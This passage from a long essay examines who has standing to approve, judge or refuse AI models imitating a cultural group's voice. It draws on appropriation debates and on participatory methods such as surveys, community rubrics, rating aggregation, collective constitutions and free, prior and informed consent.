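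### Should outsiders give up the field?

Scholars had doubts about the discipline before Brown's letter. A special issue of the *Journal of Musicology* contained an essay by Stephen Amico on "the End of Ethnomusicology" and three replies (UC Press, 2020). In one reply, *Divesting from Ethnomusicology* (2020), Aaron Fox drew on his own career to support Amico's call for a new name, but warned that renaming the field would not be enough to resolve the tensions behind people's dissatisfaction with it.

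Others want to reform how scholars work. Chavez and Skelchy object to colleagues who use "decolonization" as a label without facing what it involves, and they suggest ten practical projects. *DIALOGUES* describes applied ethnomusicology, whose practitioners try to write "with" people instead of "about" them, but asks whether collaboration has become an empty promise.

Defenders of outside scholarship had also made their case before 2020. In *The Song Is You*, Solís quoted Hardja Susilo's cheerful invitation to "appropriate all you want" and compared further argument about outsiders' rights to a tar pit. Caldwell (2021), who teaches Hindi-Urdu and was completing a doctorate in musicology, was more sympathetic to Brown, agreeing that white scholars find it extremely hard to give up authority, especially authority earned through years of research.

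In an interview for Andover's *Danielle Brown ’97*, Brown said it was far from true that someone could become an expert on a culture by studying it for some years. But Mantle Hood's thesis helped Susilo understand the Javanese modes, so Hood was a useful judge of how they work. Whether foreigners should perform the music is a different kind of question, and his research gave him no say over it.

### Different judges for different questions

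A community may object that an imitation is inaccurate, offensive or made without permission. Someone well placed to judge one of these objections may know little about another. The table is a rough guide to the possible judges.

| Who judges | Accuracy | Offence | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians | Very good on the songs, stories or knowledge in their care | Can speak for themselves | Can give it for what is in their care |
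| Expert practitioners | Very good on technique and style | Can speak for themselves | Can agree to teach or perform, but not for everyone |
| Ordinary members | Very good on everyday speech, less so on specialised arts | The best judges, if enough of them answer | Seldom able to give it alone |
| Members living elsewhere | Very good on their own community, sometimes out of date on the homeland | The best judges of how it affects them where they live | Can give it for practices of their own |
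| Elected bodies | No special skill | Can collect complaints | Can give it within their mandate |
| Outside scholars | Good on history, sources and comparison | Can report what others feel | Cannot give it |
| Users | Can say whether an answer was clear and useful | Can speak for themselves | Cannot give it |

Different people can judge a culture's voice for accuracy because a tradition contains several kinds of knowledge. In *Shadows in the Field*, a book on fieldwork that Cooley co-edited, Bruno Nettl recalls that a teacher in Tehran told him in 1969 that he would never understand Persian music, and that any uneducated Persian would grasp it better by instinct. The teacher was probably exaggerating, since classical Persian music takes years to learn, but an ordinary listener may well notice that a phrase sounds foreign before a professor does.

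Nettl also learned that two songs that sounded identical to him were different, and that two that sounded very different were the same. A developer who measures similarity with software could easily make the same mistake. If a model produces a supposedly new song in that tradition, someone who knows which differences matter has to judge whether it is new.

A custodian's authority is strong but narrow. The leaders of a Candomblé house can say which drum patterns belong only in worship, and a developer would need a very good reason to ignore that judgment. But they have no special authority over how teenagers in the same city text.

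An elected council can collect complaints of offence, but it can't overrule a woman who says she is offended. Her report doesn't show that most of her neighbours feel the same, or that the offence is reasonable. To establish either, a developer needs answers from many more people and some idea of what they thought they were objecting to.

People most often accept the wrong judge on questions of permission. Hugo Zemp was the ideal person to identify Afunakwa's voice on the Deep Forest album, but he could not consent for her. Herbie Hancock's feeling of kinship with African musicians gave him no authority to consent for the Ba-Benzélé either.

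Elected bodies are useful here because they have a procedure for reaching decisions. Nguyen and Strohl draw on work by the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List about group agents, which are groups organised well enough to make decisions as a group. For example, most members of the American Medical Association presumably believe that climate change is real, but this is not the association's position unless the association adopts it under its own rules. Some Native American tribes have governments that can make decisions in a similar way. But a council elected to run schools and roads may have no authority over one family's songs.

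Users seem to have the weakest standing to judge, because those from outside the group can reward a stereotype without recognising it. Yet they have much influence in practice, since companies can record which answers they like and train models accordingly. Users are also essential witnesses to misrepresentation. Only the museum's visitors, for example, can say whether they took the invented Baegu grandmother for a real woman.

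### Is one objection enough?

Adrienne Keene, a professor of Native American studies, thinks these distinctions ask too much of people who just want others to stop. She wrote on her blog, *Native Appropriations*, to a woman called Christina about a feathered headdress. War bonnets traditionally belong to respected people who have earned the right to wear them, and shops had been selling imitations as fashion accessories. In a passage that Nguyen and Strohl quote, Keene complained that community members have to give calm, point-by-point rebuttals and then listen to others mock them as oversensitive. "The burden of proof is on us, not you," she wrote. "Why can't we, as the cultures you're 'respecting' simply say 'no'?"

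Nguyen and Strohl call this position claim deference. It holds that an objection from a member of the group is reason enough for outsiders to stop, whether or not the member can justify it. Keene's argument concerns the burden of giving reasons as well as respect. If outsiders may carry on until someone persuades them, they can win by being stubborn, and the people who already have the least influence must do all the persuading.

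It is harder to decide who has standing to judge when members of a culture disagree. In 2015 Boston's Museum of Fine Arts displayed Claude Monet's *La Japonaise*, a portrait of his wife Camille in a kimono, and invited visitors to try on kimonos in front of it. The Japanese broadcaster NHK had developed the event for an exhibition in Japan and supplied the garments. A small, multi-ethnic group of protesters stood in front of the painting with signs condemning the event as cultural appropriation. Japanese counter-protesters then came in kimonos to defend it, including a language teacher whose sign welcomed exhibits that shared Japanese culture. The museum stopped letting visitors try on the kimonos.

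Nguyen and Strohl object to claim deference as a procedure, but don't say whether the museum should have offered the kimonos. Claim deference gives the strictest members of a group a veto over everyone else. In Boston, it would have meant ignoring both the Japanese organisers and the Japanese people who came to support them. An outsider who defers automatically may think she is staying out of the argument, but she is settling it for one side.

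This is a good objection to a general rule, but it barely weakens Keene's example. Nguyen and Strohl accept that the great majority of people to whom the war bonnet matters seem to oppose its use as a fashion accessory, and that few if any actively support it. Keene was asking outsiders to respect a widely shared wish, and she was right that nobody should have to write an essay each time.

The two sides in Boston may also have been judging different things. According to the scholar Julie Valk, whose analysis Nguyen and Strohl cite, the protesters opposed Western appropriation of Asian culture in general. An Asian American of any background could reasonably have views on how such an event affects the way Americans treat her, an effect that people in Japan are less likely to experience. But this doesn't give a Korean American protester the authority to decide that outsiders may not wear kimonos,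 just as NHK's approval could not show that the event would harm nobody in Boston. If the museum had treated these as separate questions, it might have kept the kimonos and changed how it presented them.

Nguyen and Strohl also warn against what they call runaway defaults. Suppose an outsider resolves to leave a practice alone until the group unanimously permits it. A large group never will, so she will refuse to join in even if nearly everyone invites her. A more optimistic outsider who does as he likes until the group unanimously objects will never have to stop. Both have chosen a standard that the group cannot meet, so each keeps following the default they started with.

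A chatbot needs a default for when a user asks it to speak in a group's voice. Refusing every request favours the group's strictest members, while granting every request favours the most permissive. A single objection should at least prompt the company to investigate. This makes the company do the work, as Keene wanted, without letting one person decide for the rest of the group.

### Who counts as an insider?

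All of this assumes that someone can tell members from outsiders. Nguyen and Strohl illustrate the problem with a man who wears a biker's leather jacket and has motorcycle tattoos but has never ridden a motorcycle. He calls himself a biker, but the outlaw bikers call him a poser. The bikers could vote on whether he is one of them, but they would first have to decide who counts as a biker and can therefore vote.

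Erich Hatala Matthes examined the danger of too simple an answer to this question in a 2016 article, "Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?". Essentialism here means treating a culture as if it had fixed features that all its real members share. Protecting a group from outsiders requires a test of membership, but Carnegy-Arbuthnott explains that such a test can reinforce damaging stereotypes about the group. A Baegu woman who works in a bank and prefers reggae might fail a test designed to find "authentic" Baegu, although her opinion of the museum's grandmother is as relevant as anyone's.

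Developers can make the same mistake when they recruit judges. If they choose people who fit their idea of the group, those people will probably approve of a model that fits the same idea. Matthes's worry therefore applies to the judges as much as to the persona.

Nguyen and Strohl think Matthes has not escaped the membership problem. His theory seems to avoid asking who belongs to a group because it is based on oppression, but someone still has to decide which borrowings are exploitative. If the group decides, Matthes needs to know who is in it, and if outsiders decide, the theory becomes paternalistic. The difficulty is real but perhaps smaller than they suggest, because some evidence of exploitation, such as a contract that paid a singer nothing, doesn't depend on anyone's membership.

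A group can also have clear boundaries and still disagree. Nguyen and Strohl say that outsiders should then respect that the group hasn't settled what it wants, just as friends should stay out of a couple's argument. In one of their examples, a well-meaning white man called Brady reads a few blog posts by Vietnamese Americans who dislike white-owned pho restaurants, and tries to organise a boycott. Nguyen and Strohl think it is fine for him to tell others that some Vietnamese people object. His mistake is trying to enforce that view without finding out what the rest of the group thinks.

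Carnegy-Arbuthnott draws a more drastic conclusion from the same facts. If the group's decision is what makes outsiders' use of a practice wrong, and the group hasn't decided, outsiders have no boundary to breach. The objectors can still complain of harm or oppression, because those complaints depend on evidence and don't need a majority.

A company that wanted to avoid honoring a group's request could look for one member who approved, pay her as a consultant and announce that the community was divided. Carnegy-Arbuthnott's ownership theory is especially vulnerable because it requires full agreement. Nguyen and Strohl's is less vulnerable because they discount an insignificant amount of dissent, but they don't specify how much that is. Under either theory, a company shouldn't choose the dissenter itself.

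### What makes someone a spokesperson?

Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because they found her work disempowering for Native authors. Cameron agreed, without anyone needing to show that she had got a detail wrong.

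Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand and weigh what the speaker says. Privileged people who speak for oppressed people may therefore strengthen the oppression they mean to fight. But she did not want everyone to speak only for themselves, because that could leave people without allies and let the privileged avoid responsibility. She wanted speakers to question their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say and remain accountable for it. Her test was what speaking would likely do for the people spoken about, so a speaker's identity alone doesn't decide whether they should speak.

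The philosopher Wendy Salkin studies informal political representatives, people who represent groups that never elected or appointed them. In her account, someone becomes such a representative when an audience treats them as speaking for the group, even if they never wanted the role. Because the role gives them influence over how others see the group, they acquire duties towards its members, such as consulting them and listening to their criticism.

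Brown's letter shows how little control a speaker may have over whether others treat her as a representative. She wrote that her thoughts were her own and did not represent anyone else's, though she expected many people to recognise their experience in them. Within weeks, hundreds of scholars had declared "We're with Dr. Brown" and treated her letter as the agenda for a whole field. Jarren, the AI-generated wildlife presenter, also said that he was not there to represent any culture. On Salkin's account, such a disclaimer is not enough if the audience still treats the speaker as a representative.

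Audiences can also mistake a report for an endorsement. Adam Gussow, the white harmonica player who described "black bluesism", set out that view in its strongest form in his book *Whose Blues?*. The passage shocked a reader, and Gussow replied in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *In Response to* that he was voicing one of two opposed positions and meant, "This is how one important group of contemporary blues people feel." A chatbot that sets out a group's position persuasively runs the same risk, especially when users see only a copied extract.

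An audience's attention can make someone a spokesperson in practice, but their legitimacy depends on whether the group they speak for chose or accepted them, whether they consult its members, and whether the members can correct or replace them. Elections provide a formal way to meet most of these conditions. Informal spokespeople have to earn their legitimacy and may lose it without a vote.

### Could a model represent anyone?

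A model could quite easily meet Salkin's condition for being an informal representative. If donors took the replies of Amina, the simulated Sudanese refugee, as the refugees' own answers, Amina would meet it. Fulfilling the duties of the role would be harder. When a donor asks a human spokesperson something new, she can say that she needs to ask the refugees first. Amina would answer at once, and nobody in the camp would know.

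A community could set up a model to behave better. For example, a tribal government might run a chatbot that repeats only positions the tribal council has adopted and refers all other questions to it. The chatbot would have roughly the authority of a recorded telephone message. People could rely on it because the council had approved its words and would take responsibility for them, not because it imitated tribal members well.

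*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that a language model might approach impartiality by combining many people's standpoints into a "view from everywhere". People see questions of justice from their own social position, and the philosopher John Rawls tried to correct for this by imagining that they chose society's rules without knowing who they would be. A language model has no single race, class or childhood, but it has learned from the words of people with many different ones.

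If so, a model might be a fair judge between the two groups at the Boston museum. Neuman recognises that the main obstacle is deciding how much each voice should count. Weighting people by number would favour opinion in Japan, whose population vastly outnumbers Japanese Americans. Weighting them by vulnerability might favour the protesters. Neuman concedes that there is no neutral answer and that training text overrepresents affluent, English-speaking people. A model could still help by setting out both cases and showing how the verdict changes with the weights. The paper proposes tests of models' impartiality, including dilemmas about invented peoples (the Orins, Belans and Taves), but it reports no results.

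The paper's discussion of personas is more important for deciding who may speak. Neuman distinguishes three levels of imitation. Lexical mimicry reproduces a group's typical words and stories, and attitudinal mimicry reproduces its average survey answers. Structural reconstruction also reproduces how members weigh competing interests, how they disagree and how their answers change with the wording of a question. Neuman thinks only structural reconstruction would justify treating a persona as a serious simulation of how members reason. The models tested by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues fell short, because their answers varied far less than real people's.

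Neuman argues that even a perfect simulation would not be enough, because people "possess not only opinions but political standing." A government with a duty to consult a community cannot fulfil it by asking a model what the community would say, a practice Neuman calls "technocratic ventriloquism".

Suppose a government plans a dam and has a model that correctly predicts that 62 per cent of a village would vote against the dam. The model also predicts every argument the villagers would make and how many would change their minds after a public meeting. The usual objection to simulations, that they get people wrong, no longer applies. The government might argue that holding a real meeting would just waste people's time.

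Even if the simulation made no errors, the villagers would still have lost something, so Neuman's distinction would still hold. At a meeting they could demand better terms, hold the minister to a promise or refuse to leave, whereas a prediction doesn't bind anyone. Predicting that they would vote no also doesn't count as their vote, just as correctly guessing that a patient would agree to an operation doesn't count as consent. If Nguyen and Strohl are right, some of a group's boundaries don't even exist until its members set them, so there may be nothing yet for the model to predict.

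However, it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. A novelist who uses a persona to try out dialogue has no duty to consult a whole community. Neuman also accepts that officials could use well-tested simulations to anticipate objections before they meet the people concerned. In the dam example, that could improve the meeting, as long as the government still held it.

The hardest cases involve people who cannot answer. Doctors sometimes ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and a model trained on the patient's letters might conceivably guess better than her brother. He still has a role the model lacks because he knew her, the law may recognise him and others can hold him to account. But his guess matters only because she can't speak, whereas the refugees in Amina's camp can speak for themselves. Aid workers already know how to reach them, since the test of Amina's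 accuracy relied on surveys of real people.

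## How can developers ask a community what it thinks?

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to reach people who can speak for themselves. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google (2026) surveyed 5,629 adults online in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. Other researchers have run workshops, collected ratings or asked people to write rules for a model. These methods usually let each person say more, but hardly any give participants power over what the developer does next.

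### Thirteen countries, one questionnaire

Respondents chose the three parts of identity that mattered most to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition came first, with 48 per cent, ahead of family (39), nationality (36) and ethnicity or tribe (34). Answers varied widely by country. Seventy per cent of Nigerians chose ethnicity or tribe, compared with 12 per cent of Italians, while 60 per cent of Italians chose education. Translation may partly explain the Italian figure for education, since *cultura* in Italian also means being well educated.

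The survey then asked whether any aspects of people's culture should "NEVER be represented in generative AI tools". The share who said yes ranged from 23 per cent in Mexico to 43 per cent in Cameroon, and people in every country mentioned religion or tradition. Van Liemt and colleagues call this a "significant global consensus", which is an overstatement, because in eight of the 13 countries more people said no than yes. But those who said yes are a large minority, and they might include most of the people who look after their culture's prayers and rituals. We can't tell, because the published results don't break the answers down by people's roles.

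Respondents meant different things even by "never". One Brazilian objected to samba and Carnival appearing "in a commercial and decontextualized manner", and one Indian objected to stereotypes of the country. Both seem to have wanted AI to depict their cultures properly rather than avoid them. A respondent in the United Arab Emirates wrote "Pyramids and Egyptian monuments", and was presumably an Egyptian living there. The survey recruited residents, so its figures for the Emirates don't describe Emirati culture in particular. Yet the paper later cites the Emirates' concern about "monuments" to support a list of things that models should refuse to depict.

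The survey also missed some people. Only 56 respondents came from Cameroon, and the survey was offered only in English in India and Nigeria. The paper's table of participants lists every Nigerian respondent as under 35. If that is right, a survey about tradition included no Nigerian elders. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes.

No model changed as a result of the survey, but the paper recommends some changes. It usefully separates things that AI should never depict, such as certain prayers, from things it should depict only when it can do so accurately. Its proposal to make models more or less likely to refuse depending on the user's location is less convincing. A model might then refuse to depict a Nigerian prayer for a user in Lagos but depict it for one in Berlin, although the people who objected to its use would be the same.

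A survey like this is more useful for deciding where to ask further questions than for answering them. If many people in a country mention sacred songs, a developer knows to look for the custodians of those songs, as van Liemt and colleagues recommend.

### Writing the marking scheme together

Developers often have one AI model grade another's work, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model, or judge, follows a rubric, which is a list of things to check. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, wanted the people whose culture the images depicted to decide what the rubric included. They worked with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both in southern India.

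The researchers chose two objects for each community. In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at real and AI-generated pictures of these objects, or listened to descriptions of them. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why. Then they listed what mattered most in a good picture. The researchers turned the participants' comments into five to ten yes-or-no questions per object, and a picture had to pass all of them.

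Participants cared about whether the object would work. People from Tamil Nadu wanted to see the leather straps on a *mridangam*, a drum used in South Indian classical music, because players use them to tune it. Participants also wanted the object to be recognisable. One said that a *Kasavu* saree from Kerala is "just a saree" without its white fabric and gold border.

GPT-4o's own rubrics were fairly good for the saree but poor for the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing notes by touch. The notetaker rubric required "a display for visual feedback", which is of no use to a blind person. Participants also expressed preferences that could not have been looked up in a reference book. Real notetakers may have a braille or an ordinary keyboard, but blind participants preferred pictures with braille keys, partly because these fitted their campaign for more public spending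 on accessible technology.

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image models. A researcher and GPT-4o each marked the pictures using the community's rubrics. The last column of this table shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher.

| Object | Pictures the researcher passed | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
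|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| *Kasavu* saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan Vallam* (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 78 to 88 per cent of the time, but rejecting every picture would have done at least as well for every object except the cane. GPT-4o was usually too lenient. It passed 17 per cent of the boats, although the researcher passed none. Agreement was 98 per cent on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent on whether braille dots formed a real character and 46 per cent on whether a drumhead was made of the right material. The rubrics look more useful than the automated judge because they show a developer exactly what is wrong with a picture.

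The study also shows how easily a small consultation can favour spokespeople who are easy to reach. The researchers recruited through their own networks and ran every workshop in English. They were careful to treat participants as experts on their own lives, not as representatives of everyone in Kerala, but a company that borrowed the method might be less careful. British participants received £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees (about £5), a larger gap than the difference in prices between the two countries would explain.

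Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures. When they disagreed strongly about a feature, such as red reflective tape on a guide cane, the researchers left it out. Johnson and colleagues admit that this risks repeating the dominant view. They also describe the workshops as consultation, because participants had no control over the finished rubrics. The project produced a way to measure image models but did not retrain any.

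### Training on people's ratings

Developers can use ratings to change the model itself. Ali and colleagues' American and German raters often disagreed, even within a single group. The researchers also tested the effects of different ways of handling that disagreement.

Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, on scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters gave the same reply different scores about 85 per cent of the time. On average, men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on the results, and measured how much each version reduced toxic replies.

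| What the training data kept | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's made a difference of 0.084, compared with 0.035 for training on women's ratings instead of men's. How developers combine ratings, which participants never see, can therefore matter more than who the participants are. A company could recruit a balanced group of raters and still lose much of the benefit by keeping only the majority's rating.

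Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. The poor result for unanimous ratings is weak evidence for this, because raters agreed on so few replies that the model had little to learn from. The result for averaging is more informative, because averaging reduces a reply's ratings to one number, as majority voting does, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all. Perhaps majority voting mainly loses the strength of people's objections. If three people score a reply 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority's score is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the third person's stronger objection.

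A more basic limitation of the study is that GPT-4o-mini measured the final toxicity. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but if women and men disagree about what is toxic, a single score can't show whether either group would be happier with the new model. The researchers could have found out by showing the new replies to the original raters.

These raters were paid and knew their answers would help train models. Many people who do such work have worse conditions. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, describe companies outsourcing this work to marginalised groups and setting unrealistic workloads, which can lead to unpaid overtime. Workers under that pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants. A Black rater who suspects a company wants exaggerated slang may reward it, even if she finds it ridiculous. Hiring raters from a community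 therefore doesn't guarantee that the company will learn what the community thinks.

### Asking people to write the rules

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model revises its own replies to fit the principles, and further training rewards replies that follow them. People can read and dispute such a list much more easily than thousands of ratings. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried letting members of the public write a constitution.

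In the experiment, reported in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and suggestions that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as reporting crimes.

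To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

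*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is slightly unfair, because the formula lets a fairly small group block a statement that most people like. But a group can do this only if the software detects it from patterns in the votes. The recruitment firm didn't supply data on race, and a sample of 1,002 Americans would probably include nobody from a very small people. The method was designed to find rules that a broad public could live with, so it is of little use to a community that wants to say how others should imitate it.

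In the experiment, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on nine measures than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. It is less clear that the public's particular principles caused these differences. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

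According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, even though it acknowledged that the two constitutions had little in common. Participants had no way to make the company adopt more of them.

In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked far fewer people but let them discuss their views. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, who took part as women, Latinos, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Experts on hate speech first listed typical slurs and stereotypes about each group. The researchers used these to generate conversations in which a chatbot said something questionable, and chose borderline cases. Participants, who were paid $150 each, rated the conversations on their own and then discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the discussions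 into rules, which experts then reviewed.

Discussion can reveal why a reply is offensive, and people may change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. Voting on short statements allows much less of this. But the researchers had chosen the topic, harmful speech, before anyone joined. Someone who didn't want a chatbot to imitate her community at all would have had to raise that herself. The groups were also very broad. "Southeast Asian" covers Vietnamese, Filipino and Javanese Americans, among many others, and 12 people can't speak for all of them. The project produced a written set of rules, which the researchers compared with three sets that AI developers had published.

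OpenAI also funded experiments in collective decision-making through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the major companies have clearly explored such approaches but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way.

### One community, three answers

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to tell stories in the manner of a people with 1,000 members. It plays every member a sample and asks whether they approve. Even if nobody refuses to answer, the company still has to combine the answers.

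| Group | Members | Approve | Number who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living abroad | 700 | 70% | 490 |
| Living at home | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Custodians of the stories | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Counting heads gives a comfortable majority in favour:

$$\frac{490 + 100 + 5}{1000} = 59.5\%$$

If the company gives each group equal weight, the majority disappears:

$$\frac{70 + 40 + 10}{3} = 40\%$$

If the custodians have a veto, the answer is a clear no, because 45 of the 50 disapprove. These calculations use the same opinions, and the arithmetic in each is correct.

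Each method has a reasonable defence. Counting heads treats members as equals. Averaging the groups stops the large community abroad from outvoting everyone else, but it gives each custodian 14 times the weight of a member living abroad. The average also depends on who defines the groups. If the company counted members in Australia and members in Britain as separate groups, each with 70 per cent approval, the average would rise to 47.5 per cent. A veto makes sense for stories in the custodians' care, but not for the way people gossip at the market.

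The formula from Collective Constitutional AI would come close to giving each group a veto here. For these three groups, it gives $0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.028$, far below the cut-off of 0.723. Even 89 per cent approval in all three groups would fall short.

Real surveys also miss some groups more than others. If half the members abroad answered an online questionnaire but only a tenth of the custodians and other members at home did, approval would appear to be about 67 per cent. The company might report this in good faith as the community's opinion.

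A company should therefore decide how it will calculate the result before it sees the answers, preferably with the community's agreement, and publish the figures for each group. Otherwise it can pick whichever calculation suits it. A better question might also remove some of the disagreement. For example, the custodians might object only to three sacred stories, which most people abroad have never heard. The company could then leave those three out, but it wouldn't discover this option by asking a single yes-or-no question.

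### Keeping the minority's wording

Some disagreements remain however well the company asks. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing them into the constitution itself. The constitution would be for a national language model, with Denmark as the example, and citizens and a deliberative committee would keep revising it. Each provision would be labelled "settled" if nobody has a serious objection, "contested" if people still disagree in good faith after discussing it, or "underdetermined" if the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the law differs between countries.

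A contested provision would include the minority's wording next to the main one, with equal standing and a note of who proposed it and why. To qualify, a disagreement must survive informed discussion and concern values rather than facts, and the minority view must be held by a recognisable group rather than a few individuals. The committee would write both versions so that readers don't reject the minority's because it is badly written. Over time, the record would also show whether the same group kept losing.

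The custodians' objection would probably qualify, and recording it would be more honest than announcing 59.5 per cent approval. But the chatbot still has to respond when a user asks for a story. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both views, follow the main wording by default or refer the matter to a person. Presenting both views works well when a user asks about the dispute, but it doesn't help much when the user asks for the story itself, because the chatbot must either tell it or decline.

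The evidence for the proposal comes from a computer simulation, in which the constitution stayed stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the committee's members meant well. This result is reassuring about sabotage, but it offers little evidence about the harder problem in the example, where all 1,000 people are sincere.

### Categories that arrive before the people

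Consultation can also fail before anyone has answered a question. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses the term "ontological flattening" for one such failure, in which a system reduces an idea that people dispute, such as safety or belonging, to a fixed technical category and treats that category as neutral. An ontology here is the system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence.

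Mushkani sets four conditions for the diagnosis. The idea must be contested or depend on its context. The system must fix it as a category, score or rule. Disagreement or uncertainty must be lost in the process. The people affected must have no real chance to challenge or revise the category. These conditions are meant to exclude ordinary simplification, which every computer system needs. A simplification is acceptable if its makers explain it, limit its use, keep a record of dissent and let people revise it.

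Mushkani's examples come from three related projects on cities. In one, 30 community organisations took part in a two-year process to improve AI images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and inclusivity. People then compared pairs of images, and the training process reduced their judgements to simple preferences by majority vote. The trained model did better than the original. However, participants had often marked pairs as neutral, and a forced preference doesn't record whether they were undecided or may have thought that a picture couldn't show what mattered.

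In another project, 12 people rated 60 places for inclusivity, and a model extended the ratings to about 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity partly to acceptance and belonging, but the model scored streets only on their appearance. A tidy street could score well even if some people felt unwelcome there. Mushkani, who worked on these projects, admits that they illustrate the theory but don't prove it.

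The Google survey faced a similar risk when it asked people to rank cultural categories based on lists from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. "Performing arts" and "oral traditions" were separate items, but a lullaby belongs to both. A developer also couldn't learn from such a ranking that a particular song belongs to one family. The survey's open questions let people say so, which is a good reason to include such questions.

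Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, thinks researchers should start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", because any fixed definition risks stereotyping the people it describes. The "when" refers to the situations and relationships in which something matters as part of a culture. This advice is somewhat abstract, but a developer could follow it by asking people about particular uses. A Baegu woman, for example, may not care how a banking app greets her but care very much how a museum presents her grandmother's songs.

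### From being heard to having a say

Critics of participation call consultation that looks inclusive but changes nothing "participation-washing". It happens most easily when a company consults people after it has made the important decisions. For example, a company that invites speakers of a dialect to choose between two versions of a chatbot's slang has already decided that the chatbot will use their slang. Of the studies described here, only the Google survey directly asked people whether AI should leave anything alone.

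Mushkani proposes an audit that would make this harder to disguise. For each stage of a project, an auditor would look for documents showing what participants had the power to do. The museum with the invented Baegu grandmother would be consulting Baegu women if it asked them to comment on her script. They would have a veto if they could stop the exhibit from opening, and a right of appeal if a named staff member had to answer their later complaints. A photograph of a workshop would show only that the museum had consulted them. Mushkani presents the framework as preliminary, and nobody has yet tested whether such audits improve anything.

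Taking part is also work, and Mushkani warns of unpaid labour and consultation fatigue. He would require payment, translation and a duty to respond, which can be expensive for a company whose model imitates thousands of communities. Johnson and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, in which members check a rubric that an AI model has drafted. If the draft is roughly right, they correct it, and if it is badly wrong, the company organises proper workshops. This would save everyone's time on the saree and still catch the problems with the braille notetaker. However, members would start from the model's draft and may not think of what it leaves out.

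*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes beyond consultation and asks how communities could "obtain true authorship of models that serve them". Peter and Devlin offer one answer, using video game characters as their example. A community would train and own a small add-on that makes a shared model speak in a way its members accept. Members who disagreed could make their own version, so nobody would have to calculate a single verdict for everyone. Peter and Devlin haven't built such a system, and they accept that many communities lack the money, time or technical skill to build one. They suggest that universities could develop the tools or public funds could pay for them.

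## How could a community grant, limit or refuse permission?

A community that owned the add-on Peter and Devlin describe could switch it off at any time. Most communities face a model that somebody else owns, and being consulted doesn't let them stop it. Even if every participant in the surveys and workshops run so far had objected, the developers could still have carried on. To refuse effectively, a community needs either a rule that developers must follow or something that developers can't get without asking.

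### Free, prior and informed consent

The usual standard for dealings with Indigenous peoples is free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody threatens, bribes or rushes the people giving it, prior if they give it before the project starts, and informed if they understand what they are agreeing to. AI companies have trouble getting prior consent because they typically collect data first and hear objections later. Archives have trouble showing that people gave informed consent to uses that did not exist when they were recorded. Afunakwa may have been happy to let Hugo Zemp record her singing in 1970, but nobody could have explained a voice generator to her then.

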